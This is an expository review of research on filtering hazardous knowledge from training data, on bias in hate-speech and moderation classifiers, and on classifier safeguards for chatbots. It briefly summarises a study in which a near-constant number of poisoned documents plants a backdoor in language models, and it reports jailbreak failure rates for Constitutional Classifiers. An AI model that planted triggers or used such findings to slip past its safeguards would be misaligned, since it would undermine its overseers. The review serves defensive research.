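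The filter that Chen and colleagues chose cut accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. They call this a 33% reduction because they count from the 25% that a model would get by guessing: (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33. The other two-thirds of the model's above-chance accuracy remained. They found no significant loss on harmless tests.

They also read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched their definition of harm, which is evidence about the classifier's precision but not its recall.

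### How much a small error rate costs

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured the effect of filtering errors directly. They tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology, using medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their main method filters individual tokens, so it can cut a medical phrase from an otherwise harmless page. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tested how well each could predict medical text.

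For the largest model, token filtering had the same effect on medical text as cutting the training compute (the amount of calculation) by a factor of 7,000. Filtering whole documents was like cutting it by a factor of about 30. The figure of 7,000 probably involves some extrapolation, because the smallest model in the series would have used roughly 1/900 of the largest one's compute. The document classifier had the higher F1, 0.94 against 0.89, but the two scores measure different tasks, and neither measures how much medicine the language model learns.

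Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by randomly flipping some of their best classifier's decisions. The first small increases in error made the filter much less effective, while later ones mattered less. Random errors do more harm in the filter's decisions than in a classifier's training labels, where they can average out. When the finished filter wrongly keeps medical text, the language model trains on it, and the text is just as informative whether the error was random or systematic.

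Suppose a corpus of 10 billion tokens contains 500 million medical ones, and a filter removes exactly those. Flipping 5% of its decisions at random would put 25 million medical tokens back. It would also remove 475 million tokens of other text, a larger number because other text makes up 95% of the corpus.

A team with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. Rathi and Radford tried filters that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. The most aggressive filters removed nearly all the medical text and much of the other text. Larger models could still learn other subjects from what was left, but performance on non-medical text was worse at every model size. A team would need plenty of computing power and spare data to accept that loss.

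They also tested classifiers that learned from weak labels. A very small model, trained on varying amounts of data, labelled new examples, and a larger model learned from those labels. The small model's errors were systematic, unlike the random flips. The larger model became more accurate than the small one at labelling tokens, as the theory of weak-to-strong generalisation allows, but was consistently less accurate at labelling documents. One possible reason is that a document supplies hundreds of labelled tokens but only one document label, so a token classifier has far more examples to learn from.

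Expert seed sets usually have one label per paper, and Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier could learn from such labels. They gave every token in a document the document's label, and the classifier was only slightly worse than one trained on separate token labels. A team could therefore try token filtering without asking its experts to mark individual phrases. But the test was on medicine, a large and familiar subject, and the models that supplied the labels were far more capable than the ones trained on the filtered data. Labels for obscure weapons research would probably be less reliable.

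### Training that tolerates missed documents

All these filters have the same weakness, which is that the language model learns normally from any harmful text they miss. Shilov and colleagues propose a method called selective gradient masking, which tries to confine harmful knowledge to a part of the model that developers can later delete. It works as follows:

1. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups: confidently harmful, confidently harmless, and everything else.
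2. The developers reserve a small part of the network for the harmful subject. In one experiment, this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer.
3. When the model trains on confidently harmful text, the program calculates an adjustment for every parameter, then cancels the adjustments outside the reserved part.
4. When it trains on confidently harmless text, the reserved part is off, so the model learns to manage without it.
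5. When it trains on the remaining text, every parameter can change as usual.
6. After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method differs most from filtering in its fifth step. Once the reserved part has started to specialise in the harmful subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mostly that part. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the adjustments that different kinds of text produced.

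They first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two numbers the leakage:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%

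In the largest model in this experiment, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. An ordinary filter's leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage also fell consistently as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

These figures are encouraging for labels that are missing at random, but less so for a coverage gap. An unlabelled Spanish story closely resembles the labelled ones, so it makes sense that the same part of the network would handle both. But if the seed set has papers and no lecture transcripts, the model may process a hazardous transcript differently from a hazardous paper.

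A confident mistake could be worse. If the classifier puts a hazardous transcript in the confidently harmless group, the fourth step switches off the reserved part, so the model can store what it learns only in the part that developers keep. The Spanish experiments didn't test this, because the harmless group contained only English. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the harmless group small and checking it carefully. In a second experiment, it held 10% of the text outside the target subject.

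That second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The aim was to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens according to Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two filters. One removed biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table expresses each model's loss of ability as an equivalent cut in training compute:

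| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Remove related articles too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures are gains, because the compute saved by filtering went to training on other subjects. Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and damaged related subjects less than the stricter filter did. It also made training on general knowledge 5% less efficient according to one part of the paper, and 6% according to another. That loss may be acceptable in return for a safety benefit, but it would be a large expense for a company training a leading model.

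The method was about as hard to undo as filtering. Restoring the lost biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 92 million for the stricter filter and 85 million for the less strict one. The experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones and measured how well each model predicted text, not whether it could answer questions or help with a task. Shilov and colleagues describe the experiments as a proof of concept.

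### Whether larger models learn more from what slips through

Larger models generally learn more from each example, so a few missed documents might be harmless to a small model but not to a large one. The evidence most often cited for this concern is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted malicious documents in pretraining data to give models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The number of malicious documents needed was nearly the same across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

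If dangerous knowledge worked the same way, filters would have to improve as datasets grew. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful documents in the smallest dataset. At the same prevalence, the largest dataset would contain 43 times as many harmful documents, so the filter would miss 43 times as many. Keeping the number of missed documents constant would require a recall of about 99.9%.

Shilov and colleagues draw this conclusion for mislabelled documents in general, but the backdoor experiments don't establish it. An attacker designs poisoned documents to teach one unusual behaviour, and nothing else in the data teaches the opposite. The harmful documents a filter misses are more varied, and each may contain only a fragment of what someone would need.

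Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they measured this by comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. The filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones. For safety, how much a filtered model knows matters more than how far it is behind its unfiltered counterpart. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few samples that a filter misses.

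*Deep Ignorance* can't settle the question either, because its models were all the same size and had relatively little training. The unfiltered model got 43% of the 868 questions right, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. With more training, the filtered models might have learned more from whatever had got through the filter.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found in *No Safe Dose* that the proportion of unsafe examples in an image generator's training data mattered more than their number. They trained the same model on different collections of images, then gave it 10,000 prompts, 90% of them designed to produce unsafe pictures.

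| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Using eight times as many unsafe images made no significant difference to unsafe outputs when their share of the collection stayed the same. But unsafe outputs rose by more than five points when the same 96,000 unsafe images were in a smaller collection. The total amount of training was the same in each case, so training repeated each image more often in the smaller collections. Tripling the model's size had little effect.

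These findings may all be correct because they concern different things. Souly and colleagues studied a single planted behaviour, Rathi and Radford a broad subject (medicine), and Friedrich and colleagues a general tendency to produce unsafe pictures. A weapons protocol is probably most like the planted behaviour in its specificity and most like medicine in how much background knowledge it requires. The most useful experiment would be to plant copies of one harmless but obscure protocol in filtered data and measure how many copies models of different sizes need before they can explain it.

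### What "0% unsafe" means

Friedrich and colleagues also trained a model on images filtered with LlavaGuard, a model that classifies images as safe or unsafe. They removed the 96,000 images, out of 7.94 million, that LlavaGuard flagged as unsafe. This reduced the flagged share of the training data to 0%, but 16.6% of the trained model's outputs were still unsafe.

One possible explanation is that LlavaGuard missed many unsafe images. To test this, the researchers ran three other safety classifiers on the images and built a stricter pool of only those that all four labelled as safe. They also made smaller versions of both pools, and a pool of real images from the web to replace the original AI-generated ones.

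| Standard for a "0%" pool | Images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe according to LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| Safe according to all four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Safe according to LlavaGuard, smaller pool | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| Safe according to all four classifiers, smaller pool | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| Safe according to LlavaGuard, real images | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

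In a majority vote, the other three classifiers labelled 1.0% of the first pool unsafe. That is about 78,000 images, nearly as many as LlavaGuard had removed. The "0%" pool was therefore almost as contaminated by the other classifiers' standard as the original collection was by LlavaGuard's.

Even so, the missed images explain only a small part of the unsafe outputs. Restoring the 96,000 flagged images raised the unsafe share of outputs by about four percentage points, so a similar number of missed images might account for about as much. The stricter standard lowered the unsafe share by 3 points in the large pools and 1.5 points in the small ones. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the model can assemble unsafe images from individually safe parts.

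Dangerous scientific knowledge may be harder for a model to assemble from harmless data than violent imagery is. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language. A model trained on images of knives and people can combine them into a violent picture, but it can't easily work out an unpublished laboratory measurement from a general biology textbook.

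The stricter pool is safe only according to four classifiers, which may miss the same kinds of unsafe image. LlavaGuard also produced the output rates in the table, so any kind of unsafe image it fails to recognise would count as safe in both the training pool and the results. For the model trained on the first pool, the four classifiers' estimates of the unsafe share of outputs ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

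## Whose speech have content classifiers misjudged, and were the labels to blame?

Researchers can trace labelling mistakes most easily in hate speech classifiers, because many of the labelled datasets are public and several teams have trained models on them. The best-studied case involves tweets in African American English, a dialect that many but not all African Americans use, as do some other people.

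### African American English, from labels to classifiers

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The first had 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the second had about 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. A separate model estimated from each tweet's wording how likely it was to be in African American English. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first set and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. It had almost no correlation with "hate speech" in the first set.

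Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on held-back tweets:

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First set: non-offensive tweets called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First set: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second set: non-abusive tweets called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second set: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier flagged 46.3% of the dialect tweets that the labellers had not called offensive. It still got only 5.7% of all dialect tweets wrong, a lower error rate than on white-aligned English. Non-offensive tweets therefore made up at most about 12% of the dialect tweets in the test (5.7/46.3), which means the labellers had called at least about 88% of the dialect tweets offensive.

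The search used to find tweets for the first set helps explain this. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, note that it relied on a list of hate speech terms, some of which are common in African American English. It therefore collected too many tweets in that dialect, most of them containing slurs or swear words.

Perfect labels would not have prevented the resulting errors. A phrase might be equally common in offensive and harmless tweets in the dialect. If 90% of the dialect tweets in the training set are offensive, the classifier learns to give a tweet with that phrase a score of about 0.9. But the score should be 0.05 if only 5% of the dialect tweets on the whole platform are offensive.

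Both teams also ran their classifiers on tweets that nobody had labelled for abuse. On average, Sap and colleagues' first classifier rated dialect tweets 38.7% likely to be offensive and white-aligned tweets 18.5% likely. In a smaller collection of tweets by users who had reported their race, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. The gap may be smaller there because many African Americans tweet in standard English much of the time.

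Davidson and colleagues trained simple word-counting classifiers on five datasets, then ran them on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used language typical of Black neighbourhoods and 14.5 million by people who mostly used language typical of white ones. The classifiers applied nine of the eleven labels for racism, sexism, other abuse and spam significantly more often to the first group's tweets, at 1.1 to 2.7 times the rate for the second group's.

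Only the "racism" label from a 2016 dataset went more often to the white-aligned tweets, and the classifier gave it to just 0.3% of them. Most of that dataset's racist examples were anti-Muslim, and hardly any contained slurs against Black people. The dataset therefore barely covered anti-Black racism, and the classifier probably missed most of it.

Expert labellers did not solve the problem. For another of the five datasets, feminist and anti-racist activists labelled tweets from the same search as the 2016 set. A model trained on their labels classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist 2.0 times as often as white-aligned ones, compared with 1.7 times for one trained on the earlier labels. Davidson and colleagues suggest that activists may have similar biases to academics and crowdworkers. But the tweets selected by the shared keyword search could have caused the gap in both cases.

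### What changed when annotators knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested the labelling itself. They had three separate groups of crowdworkers judge the same 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each group. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race.

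When workers saw only the text of tweets in African American English, they said 42.5% of the time that the tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they considered the author's race. When asked whether the tweets offended them personally, they said yes 26.9% of the time with only the text and 18.0% when they considered race. Knowing the dialect did not significantly change their answers about personal offence.

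This is the best evidence that the labels were partly to blame, since the tweets were identical and only the instructions changed. But it doesn't prove that the new labels were correct. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced. The team also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so it couldn't measure how much of the gap in false alarms better instructions would remove.

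Individual annotators' beliefs matter too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes 2022 research in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A team that recruits many such annotators will get both false positives and false negatives in its labels.

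Another approach is to correct the classifier. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training to discourage a classifier from relying on signs of African American English. False alarms on text in that dialect fell substantially, with little loss of overall performance. Not everyone has adopted such corrections. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, still scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in standard English.

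### Identity terms and missing harmless examples

A team at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, had a classifier that gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the mix of examples in its training data, which were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The classifier would therefore learn to associate the word with toxicity even if every label were correct.

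To test this explanation, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They chose passages of various lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. They gave another version of the classifier 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead. They tested all versions on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting different identity terms into the same toxic and harmless templates.

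Differences in the false positive rate between identity terms fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The team didn't change the original labels, so the improvement must have come from better coverage of harmless uses. But most of the difference remained, and the experiment can't show whether this was due to wrong labels, too few new examples or the contrast between articles and comments.

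The fix took little effort because harmless uses of "gay" are easy to find in an encyclopedia. A team can't get harmless examples of a dialect this way if people mainly use it in conversation. The team would have to sample conversations and ask people who know the dialect to label them.

### What filters remove from training data

Developers have also applied such filters to pretraining data. An early and influential example is C4, a large collection of English web pages. Its makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, which was first used to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

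Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version not filtered with the word list. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Of the 100,000 removed documents they grouped by topic, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove documents containing terms for sexual orientation, and in a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", many were neither offensive nor sexual.

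The 42% may be too high. The model that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, and some of the words it associates with African American English are also on the list. A page containing one of those words is therefore more likely both to be classified as African American English and to be removed. The list also explains little of the dialect's scarcity in C4. African American English made up 0.07% of the final documents, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11% before the list was applied.

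The fault was in the definition, which treated a word as offensive wherever it appeared. Labels can't be to blame here, because nobody labelled any documents.

Trained classifiers remove far less text, but they can have similar biases. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages collected in August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. The filters were two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters, which keep text that resembles an approved collection. "Post-colonial" here means people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

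| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
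| Quality filter based on web links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The C4 list and two of the three classifiers removed mentions of women at roughly two to four times the rate for men. Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, showed almost no difference. Part of the gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women removed. Developers may want to remove those pages. The results also concern the people mentioned on pages, who may be quite different from the people who write them.

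The classifiers often disagreed about what was harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. The classifiers' training data probably reflected different ideas of harm, so a developer who picks a classifier is also choosing a definition of harm, perhaps without realising it.

The quality filters removed more mentions of men, but they were poor at finding harmful text. The Wikipedia version removed about 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) found that a filter modelled on GPT-3's favoured student newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Such a filter has no quality labels that could be wrong. Its developers assume that the approved collection represents good writing, and text from elsewhere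 scores lower.

These biases can carry over into the language model. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that models adjusted to produce less toxic text became worse at handling African American English and mentions of minority groups. They attributed this to misleading correlations in the toxicity datasets. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind found that simple methods improved automatic toxicity scores but made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and in their dialects. After strong detoxification, people often disagreed with the scorer about the outputs it still rated as highly toxic. A developer who relied on that scorer would keep removing acceptable text and believe the model was getting safer.

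### Two failures at Meta

Failures on social media platforms are harder to trace because companies rarely publish their training data. One exception is Meta's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, which Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review. BSR's report, published in September 2022, found that Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and was more likely to leave up Hebrew posts that broke its rules.

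One cause BSR identified was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. BSR also judged that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on the Palestinian dialect, both because the dialect is less common and because the classifiers were trained on labels from reviewers who often lacked the knowledge to judge it. This resembles the American case, which also involved too few examples of a dialect and labels from people unfamiliar with it.

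Another mistake, which didn't involve a classifier, hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, from hashtag searches. A contractor had added #AlAqsa to a block list while working from a US government list that named the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades.

In January 2021, the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, considered a different kind of error. An automated system had removed an Instagram post by a user in Brazil that used photographs, some showing uncovered nipples, to raise awareness of breast cancer symptoms. Meta's rules allowed nudity for this purpose, so the written definition was not at fault. The system had failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" on the image. Its harmless examples may have included too few medical images, or it may have been unable to read the text, but the public decision doesn't settle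 which. The Board recommended that Meta regularly check a representative sample of automated removals.

### Do newer services repeat the errors?

Many websites buy moderation from an outside company instead of building their own classifier. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives results for two of its four datasets, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. The harmful texts in Civil Comments are openly abusive, while those in ToxiGen are mostly machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs.

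| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: harmful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | about 54% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The published miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen, 33.2%, appears to be a mistake. The paper also gives an accuracy of 70.3%, which implies a miss rate of about 54% with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sentences.

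Much of Perspective API's 75.4% comes from the threshold rather than from a failure to understand indirect hatred. Given a random harmful sentence and a random harmless one from ToxiGen, the service scores the harmful one higher 83% of the time. If the scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would classify about 75% of sentences correctly, compared with the 61.6% that the team measured. A website could change the threshold without any new labels, but it would get more false alarms.

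Other errors would be harder to fix. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jews, although half of the 400 were harmless. To find out why such errors happen, the researchers read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses from two of the datasets. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 15–27% of the false alarms from four of the services, but only 6% of Perspective API's. This is encouraging for Dixon and colleagues' approach, since Jigsaw built Perspective API, but other changes could also explain the lower share. However, slurs accounted for 23% of Perspective API's false alarms.

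The researchers disagreed with the test dataset's label for 2–13% of the false alarms they read, depending on the service, and for 7–12% of the misses. Bad labels therefore can't explain most of the errors they examined.

Perspective API is due to close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and many websites are turning to language models that follow a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such models on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed, meaning that members use them among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant group had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed uses.

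Agreement between the models and these judgements, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. It was lowest for the n-word, on which the best model reached only 0.04. WildGuard, a classifier built to check chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, date from around 2024, and current ones may do better.

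The comparison is also slightly unfair. The annotators answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, which can't be determined from the post alone. WildGuard classifies whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, which is a different task from the annotators'.

Some errors can't be blamed on the written policy. Llama Guard 3's policy forbids text that demeans people for characteristics such as race, which reclaimed uses of slurs don't do, yet the model flagged many of them. The policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, lists racial slurs as a violation. When Chance and Chang added a line saying that reclaimed language was allowed, ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute this to lower scores for all posts rather than a better ability to tell reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. But scores fell more for reclaimed uses (by 0.13) than for derogatory ones (by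 0.06), so the added line may have helped the model distinguish the two to some extent. Adding definitions to the prompt made two other models, Llama 3 and WildChat, less accurate.

Classifiers also remain weak in languages with little training data. *AfriGuard* (2026) finds that specialised safety classifiers do worse than general-purpose language models in African languages. Some refuse harmless requests, and others miss harm. A shortage of examples seems the most likely cause, because the general models were trained on a much wider range of text.

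### Could the posts themselves be different?

Some groups may post more of what a policy forbids, so a classifier that flags one group twice as often as another could still be accurate. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than tweets in another, and acknowledged that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson and colleagues said they could not rule out a real difference.

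They did test one version of the reply by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The most common variant of the n-word, which African Americans often use innocuously, appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with this word, the classifier trained on the first of Sap and colleagues' two datasets labelled Black-aligned tweets "offensive" 1.2 times as often as white-aligned ones, compared with 2.7 times as often among all tweets. It labelled Black-aligned tweets with the word "hate speech" slightly less often than white-aligned ones.

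That seems to support the reply, but the test could hardly have detected a gap between the groups, because the classifier labelled more than 99% of the tweets with this word as hateful or offensive in both. If many of those uses were harmless, the classifier was wrong about nearly all of them, and African Americans were wrongly flagged more often because they used the word more.

Such words can explain at most a quarter of the gap between Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets. The same classifier labelled 22.2% of all Black-aligned tweets hateful or offensive, compared with 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing the n-word variant, the word's higher frequency in Black-aligned tweets would account for only 2.1 points. "Bitch", the other word tested, would add at most 1.2. The rest of the gap must come from other features of the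 tweets.

*Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that certain topics were unusually common in tweets likely to be in African American English, and that tweets on those topics were unusually likely to be labelled "abusive". This could mean that people argue more fiercely about those topics, or that annotators misread how people talk about them.

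Changing the wording while keeping the meaning is a better test, because the content then can't explain a difference in scores. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, though speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. Hartmann and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale by swapping identity terms, such as a minority group for a majority one, in thousands of otherwise identical sentences. In harmless sentences, terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores from all five services, while terms for Latino people often lowered them slightly.

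Context is a more serious difficulty. A reclaimed slur can be friendly from one person and abusive from another, even in identical posts. If 80% of the people who post a certain sentence mean it kindly and 20% mean it as an insult, a classifier that sees only the text will misjudge at least 20% of those posts, no matter how many examples it learns from or how good their labels are. The developers would have to give the classifier information about the speaker and the conversation, which raises privacy problems, or decide whether they would rather flag friendly posts or miss abusive ones.

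## How do labelling errors reach the classifiers that block AI models' outputs?

Many of the classifiers that guard chatbots learn mostly from text that a language model wrote and labelled. Experts write rules describing allowed and forbidden content, and the model produces labelled examples from those rules. The experts' mistakes therefore enter the training data mainly through the wording of the rules.

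### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic has published the most detail about this method. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Constitutional Classifiers*, where a "constitution" is a list of rules. To build a classifier that blocks help with chemical weapons, they took these steps:

1. The team wrote a list of harmful topics, such as producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and a list of harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry.
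2. A version of Claude that does not refuse requests wrote questions on these topics, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
4. Automatic translation and rewording made the examples more varied.
5. The team added ordinary harmless conversations and trained two classifiers, one for users' prompts and one for the chatbot's replies. The second updates its score as each word of a reply appears, so it can stop an answer partway through.

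Each example gets its label from the instruction given to the model that wrote it, so the label is wrong if the model did not follow the instruction. Sharma and colleagues warn that stray refusals and off-topic answers make the classifier worse. They also excluded one batch of model-written data from the chemical classifier's training because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden topics.

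### When the rules are the seed set

The rules now serve as the seed set. If they omit a harmful topic, they produce no examples of it, which leaves a coverage gap. An ambiguous rule can produce thousands of examples with the same mistake.

Suppose a model writes 2,000 examples for each of 50 rules. One rule permits "very basic" information about chemical weapons, as one of Anthropic's does, and the model labels as permitted a kind of technical detail that the experts meant to forbid. If half of the examples for that rule contain such detail, 1,000 labels are wrong. They make up only 1% of the training set, but they may be nearly all the examples that contain such detail, so the classifier learns the mistake. Several people labelling the same examples would probably have disagreed about some of them, which would have alerted the team, but a model that applies the rule the same way every time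 produces no such disagreement.

Rules can also overlap. The published list of harmful topics includes how to get access to chemical laboratories, while the harmless list includes "accessing a college laboratory". A question about getting into a university's chemistry laboratory fits both, so its label depends on which rule the model was using. The harmless entry is probably there to stop the classifier from reacting to words alone, since others near it, such as "increasing concentration when working", repeat words from the harmful list in an innocent sense.

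Gaps in the list of harmless topics can cause false alarms. The chemical classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical chemistry, since larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. The rules may also contribute. Most of the harmless chemistry topics they list are about school, the home or industry, and few are advanced, so the training data probably contained little harmless research chemistry. In early experiments, the team reduced false alarms by adding harmless topics that a previous classifier had flagged too often, which suggests that gaps in the list had caused some of them.

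Gaps in the harmless list can also make classifiers miss harmful content. Developers choose thresholds that keep false alarms below a limit, so a classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with weapons work needs a higher threshold and lets more harmful content through. Including the examples generated from the harmless list improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by more than 40%.

Even correct examples may not fully override what a model learned earlier. The classifiers worked best when the team started from a version of Claude without safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the other versions to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful. This classifier, however, was meant to flag only chemical weapons, so its rules list making a bomb as harmless.

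### What the refusal rates count

The first system that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44% of real traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version refused about 1.74%. The later classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

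Of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude itself had not refused. This was nine times the increase in refusals across overall traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In the table, a failure is serious if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of the test's dangerous questions.

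| Design | Compute, relative to the first | Real traffic refused | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 1.87 |
| One classifier that reads each reply with its prompt | 150% | 0.038% | 0.89 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.88 |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.51 |

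A probe is a very small classifier that takes the chatbot's internal activity as its input. The chatbot computes this activity anyway, so running the probe requires almost no extra computation. The last design therefore greatly reduced the amount of computation needed.

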